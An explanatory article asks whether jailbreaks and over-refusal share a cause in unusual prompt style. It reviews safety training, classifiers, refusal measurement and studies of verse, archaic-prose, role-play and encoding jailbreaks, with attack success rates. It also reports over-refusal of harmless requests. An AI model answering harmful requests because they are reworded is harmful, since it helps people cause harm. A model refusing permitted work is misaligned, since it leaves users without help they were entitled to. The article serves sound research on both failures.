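# Do jailbreaks and over-refusal share a cause in unusual style?

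## How a language model refuses, and two ways refusal goes wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn one into a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by training it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. Refusal can go wrong in two ways: the model may answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

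A *jailbreak* is a prompt worded so that a model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreaks on a set of harmful requests. One is for a letter to somebody's employer making false accusations that would ruin the person's reputation. If a model declines to write the letter when a user asks plainly, but writes it when the user rewords the request, the reworded prompt is a jailbreak. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.

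A *false refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request, and *over-refusal* is the tendency to make this error. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a small model on typical refusals and asked it how to blow up a balloon. The model apologised and replied that it could not explain anything that might cause harm or damage.

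Researchers have blamed both jailbreaks and over-refusal on models judging a request more by its wording than by what it asks for. On this view, verse, archaic prose, dialect or role-play misleads them. Testing this claim requires some knowledge of where refusals come from and how people count them.

### Training a model to refuse

Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The developer mixes ordinary instructions and their answers with harmful requests and refusals. A small share of refusals is enough to teach a model to decline most harmful requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of the models then declined more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest declined more than 75%. However, the refusal rate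 for harmless prompts that sounded harmful also passed 20%, and the two rates rose together as training went on.

Preference training often follows fine-tuning. It uses two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how a family of open models, also called Olmo 3, was trained with fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, or roughly 5%, and about 27,000 of its 150,000 preference pairs.

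A model can learn unintended patterns from the mix of examples in these data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a safety dataset to which the researchers added short harmless requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain". Without them, almost all the short task requests in the safety data were paired with refusals, so a model trained on the data could reasonably learn to refuse short commands. Shortness would then be a refusal trigger, a harmless cue that training has tied to refusal.

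OpenAI has moved away from training its models to either answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that the older approach was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, answered one wording of a question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused another request for the same information. They trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is.

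### Safety classifiers

Some providers also use safety classifiers, separate models that score prompts or answers for harm and block those above a threshold. An input classifier scores the prompt, an output classifier scores the answer, and an exchange classifier scores the answer together with its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose first stage uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that is more accurate but uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

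False alarms can be much more common on some kinds of questions than these averages suggest. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those in a test written for experts. A chemist would therefore have had harmless questions flagged far more often than an average user. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists false alarms on harmless prompts and missed attacks as separate errors to minimise.

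A published refusal rate can therefore combine the decisions of two systems. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to each of six commercial models in August 2026. With Anthropic's Opus 5, an input classifier blocked 794 prompts, including 517 that the benchmarks labelled harmless, and the model itself refused 790. Input classifiers blocked no prompts to two of the other models. An explanation of over-refusal based only on what a chat model learned in training would not account for the half of Opus 5's refusals that came from the classifier.

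### A harm score and a threshold

As a simplification, suppose that each of these systems gives every request a harm score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so almost any threshold lets some harmful requests through and stops some harmless ones. This idea comes from signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes as modeling an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

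Two numbers describe such a system. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then, if both groups of scores follow normal curves of equal width,

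d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Lowering the threshold c increases refusal, raising both H and F while leaving d′ unchanged. This is a *threshold shift*. In this framework, only better discrimination can reduce one type of error without increasing the other.

This picture describes a classifier almost literally. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one of their classifiers so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chat conversations. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a strict mode that counts controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. Switching modes moves the threshold without retraining the classifier.

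A chat model fits this picture only approximately. It has no explicit threshold setting, and it writes its answer by sampling, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. When a model refused a harmless prompt, Jordan gave it the same prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts drew both refusals and answers, though the shares depend heavily on how one treats disputed cases. Chat models also do more than answer or refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) sorts responses into six types, including clarifying questions and limited safe help.

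The approximation is still useful. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured d′ and c in 13 models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. In every model, c was lower with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering (0.302 against 0.553 on average). Effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. The evidence comes mostly from ten open models, because the three frontier models each received only 28 to 30 requests.

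### Style, content, language and fiction

A *register* is a variety of language tied to a group, period, genre or occasion, such as verse, archaic prose or a dialect. A *stylistic shift* is a difference in register between the prompts a model receives and those used in its safety training. Such a shift might affect refusal. This would be one case of mismatched generalization, the idea that a model's safety training covers fewer kinds of prompts than its other abilities do.

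Kim and Kim divide a prompt into two signals, one for its meaning and one for its surface patterns of words. They use the division as a way of thinking and do not assume that a network stores the two separately. A suspicious word is different from an unusual register. "How do I blow up a balloon?" is in plain English, but "blow up" misleads the model because it is a *surface cue*, a phrase that appears alongside harm in training data but is not what makes a request harmful. A rhymed couplet about filling a balloon with air would have an unusual register but lack the cue. Tests of over-refusal usually use harmless questions with alarming words, so they provide little evidence about the effect of style.

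It is hard to change a request's register without changing its content. A request in verse may lose detail, so a model that answers it may be answering a vaguer and less dangerous question. Translation changes the language but not necessarily the register. A plain question in Zulu is still plain, and a model may mishandle it simply because it was trained on little Zulu. Changing the dialect has elements of both. Fictional framing, in which the user asks for a scene or addresses the model as a character, can use ordinary prose. It changes the apparent purpose of the request, which is closer to content than to style.

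### The four-cell test

To find out what style does to refusal, a study needs harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and in unusual style.

| | Plain style | Unusual style |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Answers give the baseline attack success rate | Additional answers are jailbreaks due to style |
| **Harmless request** | Refusals give the baseline false refusal rate | Additional refusals are false refusals due to style |

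An experiment unrelated to style illustrates most of the argument for this design. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests to models that accept images, first as text alone and then with a blank white image attached. The results for two of the models are below, with d′ calculated from the refusal rates using the formula above.

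| Model | Harmful requests refused, without and with image | Harmless requests refused, without and with image | d′, without and with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8%, 29.3% | 20.9%, 4.8% | 1.11, 1.12 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2%, 23.8% | 3.6%, 4.2% | 1.75, 1.02 |

The image cut refusal of harmful requests by about half in both the LLaVA model and Pixtral. The LLaVA model also refused fewer harmless requests, and it distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Pixtral refused harmless requests at about the same rate as before, so it became worse at distinguishing the two. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this difference. The LLaVA pattern was more common, since in all 14 model settings where the image clearly changed both refusal rates, both rose or both fell.

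Any study that puts only harmful requests into verse has the same ambiguity. If verse makes a model refuse less of everything, it produces jailbreaks and also reduces false refusals. A high attack success rate for verse is compatible with that, so it doesn't show that verse also causes over-refusal.

### How answers are scored

Both error rates depend on the test prompts. Jordan's six models refused at most 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older benchmark, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject.

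The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a common form of the rate counts a request as a success if any of K answers passes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Jordan's false refusal rates use one answer per prompt. Comparing an attack success rate from many attempts with a false refusal rate from one would exaggerate the first error relative to the second.

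Researchers must then decide whether each answer is a refusal. The simplest method, keyword matching, searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts it as compliance if there are none. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into languages with little training data had an attack success rate of 96.0% by this method but 2.7% according to a judge model, a language model instructed to grade answers. When they read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching overstates refusal rates for some models and understates them for others. Across all of Jordan's prompts, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges, because Opus 5 refuses in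 a conversational tone. Unusual style probably makes these errors worse, since a model that replies to verse in verse may refuse without using any stock phrase.

Judge models read the whole answer, but they also make errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless, which inflates attack success. Three small chat models used as judges tended to miss harmful answers, and the worst missed 94% of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared other judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy not far above chance once attacks, models and topics varied. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful. The choice of judge can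 also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge rated a jailbreak as less successful on Claude Haiku than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while a ChatGPT judge rated it as more successful on Haiku (64% against 36%).

Finding false refusals requires judging whether the model refused, which is a separate question from whether its reply was harmful. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a computing task, and the model declines to give instructions for violence, the reply is harmless but wrong. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) use this example in *WildGuard* to argue that harm and refusal need separate labels. Refusal seems easier to judge than harm, since two judge models that Zhang and colleagues compared agreed on 95.3% of 85,927 answers. Partial help and clarifying questions are still hard to classify, and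 a scheme with only two labels can record a clarifying question as a refusal.

Researchers check the other methods against human raters, but human raters disagree too. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal, 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful and 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful. Disagreement about prompts directly affects the four-cell test, because it changes which row a request belongs in. When a model declines a borderline request, one rater will count a false refusal and another a correct one.

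## What it would mean for the two failures to share a cause

The common-cause argument traces both errors to what a model learns in safety training. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety training covers a narrow range of styles.
2. From this training, a model learns to refuse when a prompt contains certain surface cues, whether or not the request is harmful.
3. An unusual style removes these cues from harmful requests and adds them to harmless ones.
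4. An unusual style therefore increases both jailbreaks and false refusals.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues for a single cause of this kind in systems that moderate online messages.

A weaker claim requires only that the model rely on surface cues. Such a model will answer some harmful requests that lack the cues and refuse some harmless requests that contain them, even if every request is in plain English. Both errors would then share a cause, but unusual style might not make either of them worse.

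### Does safety training cover too few styles?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) set out the idea of mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge and varied collection of text. Safety training uses much less data, of fewer kinds. The model can therefore understand some prompts that are unlike anything in its safety training, and it may follow them without refusing. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training is prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to work on new ones.

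Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests in a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests and 3% of the plain ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 3% of the encoded requests, but 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. A model has to understand an unusual prompt before the prompt can work as a jailbreak. They therefore argued that larger models would be vulnerable to more jailbreaks of this kind unless their safety training kept pace with their other abilities.

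Unfamiliar input explains only part of this result, because the prompts also told the models to encode their answers. When the researchers encoded only the requests, GPT-4 answered 9% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none, though Claude answered 38% with the full prompt. The evidence about coverage is also indirect, since Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's safety data.

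A further objection is that the training data may not determine which prompts get past a model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 small pretrained models, three for each of 25 collections of pretraining data. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, then measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The correlation in which prompts worked was 0.984 for two copies of the same pretrained model, 0.811 for two models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. Most of the difference between models therefore came from randomness in pretraining.

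This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. A correlation of 0.811 still means that models pretrained on the same data mostly fail on the same prompts. The choice of pretraining data also accounted for 49% of the variation in models' overall failure rates. The models were small, with at most a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the researchers did not compare safety data covering few styles with data covering many.

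### Surface cues as shortcuts

The premise about surface cues is an instance of shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, an image classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A classifier may also label an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. Relying on the background can therefore cause opposite errors, depending on whether the cue is missing or misleading, and the common-cause argument applies the same reasoning to refusal.

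Ordinary tests can miss a shortcut because the test data usually contain the same correlation as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Similarly, a chat model could score well on harmful and harmless requests in plain English while relying on words that happen to separate the two groups. More data of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same correlation.

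Safety data can contain very strong correlations. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines the data behind classifiers that judge whether a model's answer is harmful. In one dataset, annotators had labelled all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts as unharmful. The labels are reasonable, but a classifier could learn from them to judge any answer with refusal wording safe, whatever else it contains.

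A correlation makes a shortcut possible, but to show that a model uses it, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the decision changes. *When Refusal Looks Safe* reports a test of this kind, in which the WildGuard classifier scored 37.72% on a measure of sensitivity to refusal wording, compared with 0.71% in a control condition. This is good evidence that a safety classifier can learn a surface cue. However, the test concerned phrases in answers, so it doesn't show that chat models respond to the register of a request.

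*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) applies the argument to both errors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. After training to resist attacks, the agents missed attacks that lacked certain trigger words and refused harmless content that contained them. They also failed between 47% and 77% of harmless tasks at the first step, compared with 3% for the baseline, but the paper attributes these failures to general incompetence caused by the training, not to shortcuts. A count of failed harmless tasks would therefore overstate the effect of trigger words.

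### Does unusual style remove some cues and add others?

The premise about how style affects the cues is the weakest part of the argument. A change of style could remove cues from a harmful request, since verse may replace a blunt word with a figurative one, but it is less clear how style would add cues to a harmless request. If a model's safety data contain no verse, the model cannot have learned from them to associate verse with refusal. If the data contain many harmful requests in verse, the model has been trained to refuse them, and verse is no longer a gap in its training.

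An unusual style might lead a model to refuse harmless requests in two ways. The style might bring in words that the model already associates with harm, as when an archaic poem about a harvest mentions blades and slaughter. Or the model might treat the odd style itself as a sign of an attack, because its safety training data include jailbreaks in many odd formats.

Wei and colleagues found a hint of the second possibility. There is evidence that Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. When tested with three role-play prompts popular online, Claude refused all 32 harmful requests, but with two of the prompts it also failed to answer a harmless question about a unicorn. GPT-4 answered the harmless question with all three prompts, but it also answered 75%, 53% and none of the harmful requests, depending on the prompt. The same role-play made GPT-4 too permissive and Claude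 too cautious, so neither model clearly showed both errors. This evidence is weak because the researchers used only one harmless question.

An unusual style could also remove surface cues from harmless requests. A rewrite in verse, for example, might replace the alarming words in a typical over-refusal test. The model would then refuse fewer harmless requests while answering more harmful ones, even though reliance on surface cues would still explain both errors on requests written in plain English.

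### Three rival explanations

The *threshold shift* explanation is that unusual style moves the harm scores of all requests in the same direction, so one error rate rises as the other falls.

Gupta and Tanwisuth provide good evidence that context can have this effect, although they varied system prompts, not style. They compared vague instructions, explicit rules, and explicit rules with a default action for uncertain cases. The average criterion c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363, so the models became more willing to refuse. Discrimination hardly changed, with average d′ values of 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. d′ varied far more between models, from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on another model's reasoning to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (on a small sample).

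Jailbreaks and false refusals might also have separate causes. A model could register that a request in verse is harmful and still fail to refuse it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes this pattern in earlier research on role-play. False refusals might come from alarming words rather than from verse. A model could then have both problems, and a developer could fix one without affecting the other.

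The remaining rival explanation, *competing objectives*, also comes from Wei and colleagues. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some prompts make these aims conflict. GPT-4 answered 25% of the 32 harmful requests when the prompt added rules about how to phrase the answer, and none when the researchers reversed the rules. On this account, the instructions cause the jailbreak, and the register of the request need not matter. More training data or a larger model would not remove the conflict, because it comes from what developers train the model to do.

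Style can also have an effect through competing objectives. When the prompt required an answer in a restricted style, GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 25%. Wei and colleagues suggest that refusals are usually in a professional tone, so requiring another style makes them less likely. If a prompt in verse also asks for an answer in verse, a jailbreak could therefore be due to either the unfamiliar style of the request or the style required of the answer.

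Researchers have not settled which explanation is right. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls competing objectives and mismatched generalization a prominent hypothesis, but adds that the specific reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between a threshold shift and a loss of discrimination. Suppose harm scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and a model refuses any request scoring above 1. In plain style, harmful requests average 2 and harmless requests average 0. Both averages are one standard deviation from the threshold, so the model answers 16% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones.

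The model therefore refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, which gives d′ = z(84%) − z(16%) = 1 − (−1) = 2. The table shows three ways unusual style might change the scores while the threshold stays at 1.

| Style | Average harmful score | Average harmless score | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 2 |
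| Unusual, both averages lower | 1 | −1 | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Unusual, averages closer together | 1.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 1 |
| Unusual, averages closer together and lower | 1 | 0 | 50% | 16% | 1 |

When both averages fall by 1, the model answers half of the harmful requests and refuses almost no harmless ones. This is a threshold shift, because lowering every score by 1 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 1. When the averages move closer together, both error rates nearly double, as the common-cause argument predicts. The threshold shift produces more jailbreaks, so it would look like the more serious problem in a test that used only harmful requests.

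In the last row, the averages are closer together and both have dropped by 0.5. The drop cancels the rise in false refusals that the narrower gap would have caused, so the rate stays at 16% even though discrimination has halved. The Pixtral model showed much the same pattern when Zhang and colleagues added a blank image to its prompts. A flat false refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a style left discrimination intact, though it is evidence against the claim that unusual style increases both errors in practice.

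The four-cell test also can't show why discrimination fell. Suppose the averages stay at 2 and 0 but the standard deviation doubles to 2 because the model interprets verse less reliably. Both error rates are again 31%, the same as removing and adding surface cues would produce. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need another test, such as asking the model to restate each request in plain English.

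In a small sample, a model may refuse every harmful request, which makes H 100% and z(H) infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. With this correction, a model that refused all of 8 harmful requests and none of 20 harmless ones would have a d′ of about 3.6, and the same perfect record on larger samples would give a higher d′. Comparisons between styles therefore need samples of similar size. An unusual style might also spread out one group's scores more than the other's, and then the formula for d′ would not hold exactly.

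### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Harmful requests in unusual style | Harmless requests in unusual style | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | More answered | More refused | Falls |
| Threshold shift towards answering | More answered | Fewer refused | Unchanged |
| Threshold shift towards refusing | Fewer answered | More refused | Unchanged |
| Separate causes | Any change | Any change, unrelated to that for harmful requests | Varies |
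| Competing objectives | No change from register alone, but more answered if instructions conflict with safety | No change from register alone, and the same or fewer refused with such instructions | Unchanged by register alone |

Results for one style can rule out some of these explanations, but not separate causes, which are compatible with any result. Results for several styles are more informative. If the errors have a common cause, the styles that produce the most jailbreaks should also tend to produce the most false refusals. If styles shift the threshold by different amounts, those with the most jailbreaks should have the fewest false refusals. If the causes are separate, there should be no consistent relationship between the two error rates.

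To test for competing objectives, researchers would need to vary the request's register separately from any instructions about the answer. Several explanations may be true at once. For example, a style could lower all scores and bring the averages closer together, and a prompt could combine an unfamiliar register with instructions that discourage refusal.

### Sensitivity and invariance errors

The explanations also have different implications for remedies. Research on image classifiers provides a useful way of describing the problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, start with an input that a classifier labels correctly and then make a small change to it. In a *sensitivity error*, the decision changes although the meaning does not. In an *invariance error*, the decision stays the same although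 the meaning has changed. (Some researchers also call d′ "sensitivity", which is a different idea.)

A jailbreak that works by rewording is a sensitivity error, because the request is still harmful but the model no longer refuses. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking a failure of invariance, which also means that the decision changed when it should have stayed the same. False refusals can be either kind of error, as the following examples show.

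| | Sensitivity error | Invariance error |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request answered** | The model refuses a harmful request in prose but answers the same request in verse | The model answers a harmless request and still answers when a small change makes it harmful |
| **Harmless request refused** | The model answers a question about baking in prose but refuses the same question in verse | The model refuses to explain how to blow up a bridge and still refuses when "balloon" replaces "bridge" |

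The common-cause argument concerns the two sensitivity errors. Over-refusal tests with alarming words mostly find invariance errors, in which changing one or two words makes a request harmless but the model still refuses it.

Reducing sensitivity errors can increase invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues studied classifiers of handwritten digits trained to give the same label to every image whose pixels differ from a training image's by no more than a fixed amount. This works only if such a small difference never changes which digit a person sees. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and people agreed on a new digit for 88% of them. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images.

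The trade-off arises because the measure of distance does not match the meaning of the images. Two images of the same digit can be further apart than images of two different digits. Training a classifier to keep the same label over a short distance therefore leaves sensitivity errors, while training it to do so over a long distance causes invariance errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task. In their experiments, adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced invariance errors, but classifiers trained to resist large changes still made more invariance errors than an ordinary classifier.

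The same thing happens with text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked it by substituting synonyms, which should leave the judgement unchanged, and antonyms, which should usually change it. Training with random synonym substitutions cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 37% to 11%, but raised that of antonym attacks from 57% to 63%. They then trained the model to treat synonym versions as similar to the original and antonym versions as different. Synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time and antonym attacks 34%, both less often than with ordinary training. The trade-off was not inevitable, although synonym attacks succeeded more often than after the one-sided training.

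For refusal, the risk depends on which prompts a developer trains a model to treat alike. Training on pairs that put the same request in prose and in verse could reduce both jailbreaks and false refusals of verse, if the pairs include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If the developer uses only harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse anything that resembles them. It would then be more likely to refuse the question about the balloon, because it would have learned to respond the same way even when a change in wording makes a request harmless.

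## Harmful requests in verse and archaic prose

Research on style and jailbreaks has mostly compared harmful requests in plain style with the same requests in an unusual one, which is the top row of the four-cell test. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for verse in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of harm, and had the open model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem. They sent both versions to 25 models from nine developers, with one attempt per prompt and no follow-up messages. The average attack success rate was 8.08% for the prose and 43.07% for the poems.

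The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, about weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI systems escaping control. The poems had an average success rate of 62%. That figure has no baseline, because the paper gives no results for prose versions of the same requests.

Some of the same researchers later gave 20 pairs of poems and prose requests on the same four subjects to Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*). The model gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose requests. Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse has no effect, but these requests often succeeded in prose too, so a success rate for verse should be compared with a prose baseline.

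### Large differences between developers

The effect of verse on the 1,200 benchmark requests varied greatly from one developer's models to another's.

| Developer | Attack success rate in prose | Attack success rate in verse | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 62 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 57 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% | 56 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 49 |
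| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 46 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 38 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 23 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3 |

The rate of unsafe answers rose in 24 of the 25 models, though only from 0.82% to 1.47% in OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 unsafe answers to about seven. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current models. The variation between models is still evidence against the idea that verse works only because safety training everywhere neglects it, since models from different developers should then have been similarly vulnerable.

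The topic of the request mattered less. Verse raised the rate by at least 24 percentage points in every category. The rate rose from 11.90% to 36.54% for sexual content and from 8.07% to 52.78% for privacy violations.

Bisconti and colleagues noticed that some developers' smaller models resisted harmful requests in verse better than their larger ones. They suggest that a small model may fail to understand a figurative request, or may refuse anything that looks odd. OpenAI's two open models showed the opposite pattern. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, gave unsafe answers to 23.26% of the poems, compared with 8.94% for the larger gpt-oss-120b.

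The second suggestion matters for over-refusal because a model that refuses odd-looking prompts would also refuse harmless poems. Claude Haiku 4.5's low attack success rate could mean either that it recognised the harmful poems as harmful or that it became more cautious about verse in general.

If every safe answer counts as a refusal, verse lowered the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 91.92% to 56.93%. In a simple model with a harm score and a refusal threshold, the average harm score fell by about 1.2 standard deviations relative to the threshold, since z(91.92%) is 1.40 and z(56.93%) is 0.17. This figure is rough because it treats 25 different models as one. The effect on d′ depends on how verse changed the scores of harmless requests, which these data don't show. If those scores fell by the same amount, d′ did not change and false refusals became rarer. If they stayed the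 same, d′ fell by about 1.2. If they rose, as the common-cause argument predicts, d′ fell by more.

### What counts as a harmful answer

Three open models judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked their judgments against 2,100 human labels for 600 answers. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the poems. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) objects that this is circular. The human labels partly answer this objection, but outside researchers cannot check the rest because the poems are unpublished.

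The judges counted an answer as unsafe if it contained harmful instructions or if it only engaged willingly with a harmful request, which a model can do without giving any harmful instructions. In *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), ten open models received harmful requests rewritten in another script or with unusual spelling. The models often failed to refuse, yet specific harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of the answers for any combination of model and rewriting. A model might likewise reply to a poem with vague, useless literary commentary.

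Bisconti and colleagues think their labels are conservative and their rates probably too low, although they also note that model judges tend to overstate harm. The same judges scored the prose and the verse, so a general bias would affect both rates. The comparison would be misleading only if the judges scored answers to poems differently, for example by labeling discussion of a metaphor as instructions.

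### Archaic prose and analytical tasks

In a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, the same research group (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) wrote 40 science fiction stories with harmful content and asked models to analyse them as a literary scholar might. The average attack success rate across 26 models was 71.3%, with individual rates from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the average covers all 40 stories or only the ten most successful, so it may be too high. This study also lacks a plain-prose baseline.

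Some models that had resisted the hand-written poems did much worse on the stories. The rate rose from 0% to 38% for GPT-5 nano, from 10% to 43% for GPT-5, and from 10% to 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It fell from 100% to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The poems and stories contained different requests, so these differences are only suggestive, but they fit the researchers' view that the stories do more than change the style. A story also adds a fictional setting and a task that looks legitimate, which brings in competing objectives.

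Models that declined to analyse a story rarely pointed out its harmful content, and Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues suspect that many of these refusals came from general caution. If so, the same models might also refuse to analyse harmless stories of the same kind, but the researchers did not try any.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to five styles and 31 models. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite AILuminate requests as science fiction stories, bureaucratic documents, archaic theological prose, fragmentary texts and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. The attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests, and for the rewritten ones it ranged from 36.8% for the memoirs to 64.7% for the theological prose.

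Archaic prose therefore had the highest rate, but the archaic language may not be the reason. Each rewrite also gave the model an analytical task, which differed by style. The model had to resolve a religious debate in the theological prose and psychoanalyze the narrator in the memoirs. Galisai and colleagues designed the prompts to exploit both mismatched generalization and competing objectives, so the 28-percentage-point difference between the two styles could come from the language, the task or their combination.

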